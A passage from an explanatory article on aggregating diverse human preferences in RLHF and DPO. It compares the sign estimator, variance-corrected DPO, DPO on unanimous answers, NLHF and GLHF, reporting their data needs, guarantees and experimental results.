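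The researchers tested the sign estimator on 200 "digital twins", simulated people based on real survey answers. GPT-4o-mini estimated each twin's probability of preferring one response over another for 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The researchers then fitted a linear utility function to each twin and treated these functions as the truth. With 200,000 simulated comparisons, the angle between the estimated and true average utility vectors was 63° for RLHF and 41° for the sign estimator. The share of pairs ranked in the wrong order was about 13% for RLHF and under 8% for the sign estimator.

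The twins' utilities were not exactly symmetric, so the method tolerates some departure from its assumption. But the twins disagreed only mildly, with two twins' choice probabilities differing by about 10 percentage points on a typical prompt. When the researchers made the twins' differences larger, the sign estimator's advantage grew. These results concern estimated utilities, and a trained policy's gain in average utility could be smaller if most of the corrected pairs were close in utility.

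### Using information about who answered

The methods described so far ignore which answers came from the same person. Shirali and colleagues study what DPO can gain from that information.

Their first method needs only pairs of comparisons by the same rater. Let h be the average over users of β(u(x) − u(y)), and V its variance across users. DPO in effect assumes that the share of users who prefer x is σ(h), which is wrong when users disagree. A better approximation is

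p(x ≻ y) ≈ σ(h) + (1/2)σ″(h)V,

where σ″ is the second derivative of σ. The corrected version of DPO fits the policy with this formula.

To estimate V, the developer needs to know which answers came from the same user. If s is a user's probability of choosing x over y, the chance that a random user would choose x both times if asked twice is the average of s² across users. Subtracting the square of the average of s gives the variance of s, and dividing that by the squared slope of σ at h gives an estimate of V. Shirali and colleagues avoid asking anyone the same question twice by training a model on pairs of different comparisons by the same rater, then using it to predict the result of a repeated comparison. People's memories of their earlier answers then can't affect the results, but the method relies on predictions for a kind of comparison that may not have been in the model's training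 data.

Aiyer and Shao proved that two answers per user do not always determine the best response, so the correction cannot work for every population. In the 70/30 example, corrected DPO that starts from the reference policy still ends up slightly favouring a, even with the exact variance of s. It did better in a simulation with 40 possible responses and three types of user, where it moved towards the responses with the highest average utility while ordinary DPO favoured compromise responses.

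The second method asks for much more. One rater of every type compares each pair, and the developer keeps only the pairs on which all of them agree. Suppose there are k equally common types. The probability that all k raters choose x is the product of their individual probabilities, and likewise for y. For Bradley-Terry raters, the ratio of these two products is

exp(β · Σ (u(x) − u(y))),

with the sum taken over the types. Its logarithm is exactly kβ times the difference in average utility. With unlimited data, DPO trained on the unanimous answers, with its log-odds multiplied by k, therefore learns the average utilities and has a distortion of 1 for any KL budget.

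This solves the 70/30 example, where every method above that gives all users the same policy fails. The developer forms panels of seven users who mildly prefer a and three who strongly prefer b, and treats each panel member as a separate type. All ten agree on b in about one comparison in 6,750, and they agree on a about 1,600 times less often. The unanimous answers therefore clearly favour b, although a wins more individual votes.

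However, that takes about 67,500 individual answers for each usable comparison. Unanimity is even rarer when strong preferences conflict. If five of ten types see x as perfect and y as worthless, and the other five see the reverse, all ten agree about once in five billion comparisons at β = 4.6. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly on such answers and reliably finds the best policy has to discard every disagreement. They suggest fitting a separate reward for each type, averaging these rewards, relabelling the comparisons with the average and then running DPO. This uses all the data but requires training a reward model for each type.

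An experiment tested the unanimous-answer method by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on Anthropic's data with three artificial types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. Reward models trained on unanimous answers agreed with the true average reward on 93.9% of test pairs, compared with 89.6% for standard training. For DPO, agreement rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. The comparison gives the new method an advantage, because the researchers kept drawing answers for each pair until all three types agreed. A developer with a fixed number of answers would have far fewer training pairs.

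### Comparing the methods

The guarantees in the table assume unlimited data and raters who are representative of the users.

| Method | Data needed | Extra assumptions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF or DPO | One comparison per user | None for the first bound; clipped rewards and suitable regularisation for the second | Distortion at most F(β)² if the budget allows any policy; of order βB, up to logarithmic factors, with clipping |
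| NLHF | One comparison per user, with every pair covered | None | At most F(β) for any budget |
| GLHF | One comparison per user, plus group membership in training and in use | Groups named in advance | At most F(β) in every group |
| Sign estimator | One comparison per user | Utilities symmetric around the average | Correct ranking; distortion of 1 if utilities are also linear in known features |
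| Corrected DPO | Two or more comparisons linked to the same rater | Modest disagreement between users | None, but a better approximation than DPO |
| DPO on unanimous answers | An answer from every type of user for each pair | Known types, all equally common | Distortion of 1 for any budget |

NLHF is the safest choice for a developer who has anonymous comparisons of another model's responses and no reason to expect symmetric preferences. RLHF may do nearly as well when the data include many comparisons between responses the developer's model can produce, because the mismatch is then usually mild. When such comparisons are extremely rare, NLHF has to rely on a preference model to extrapolate. NLHF is therefore likely to help most when the model's own responses are a minority of the data but are still often compared with each other.

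A developer who can sample new comparisons from the reference policy has less reason to replace clipped RLHF, since NLHF then improves the worst case by at most a constant factor. Knowing more about the users is then likely to help more than combining their anonymous votes differently. Recording which answers came from the same person takes little effort, and PRISM and Community Alignment already include this information. Group membership is more sensitive, and the developer needs it again each time the model serves a user.
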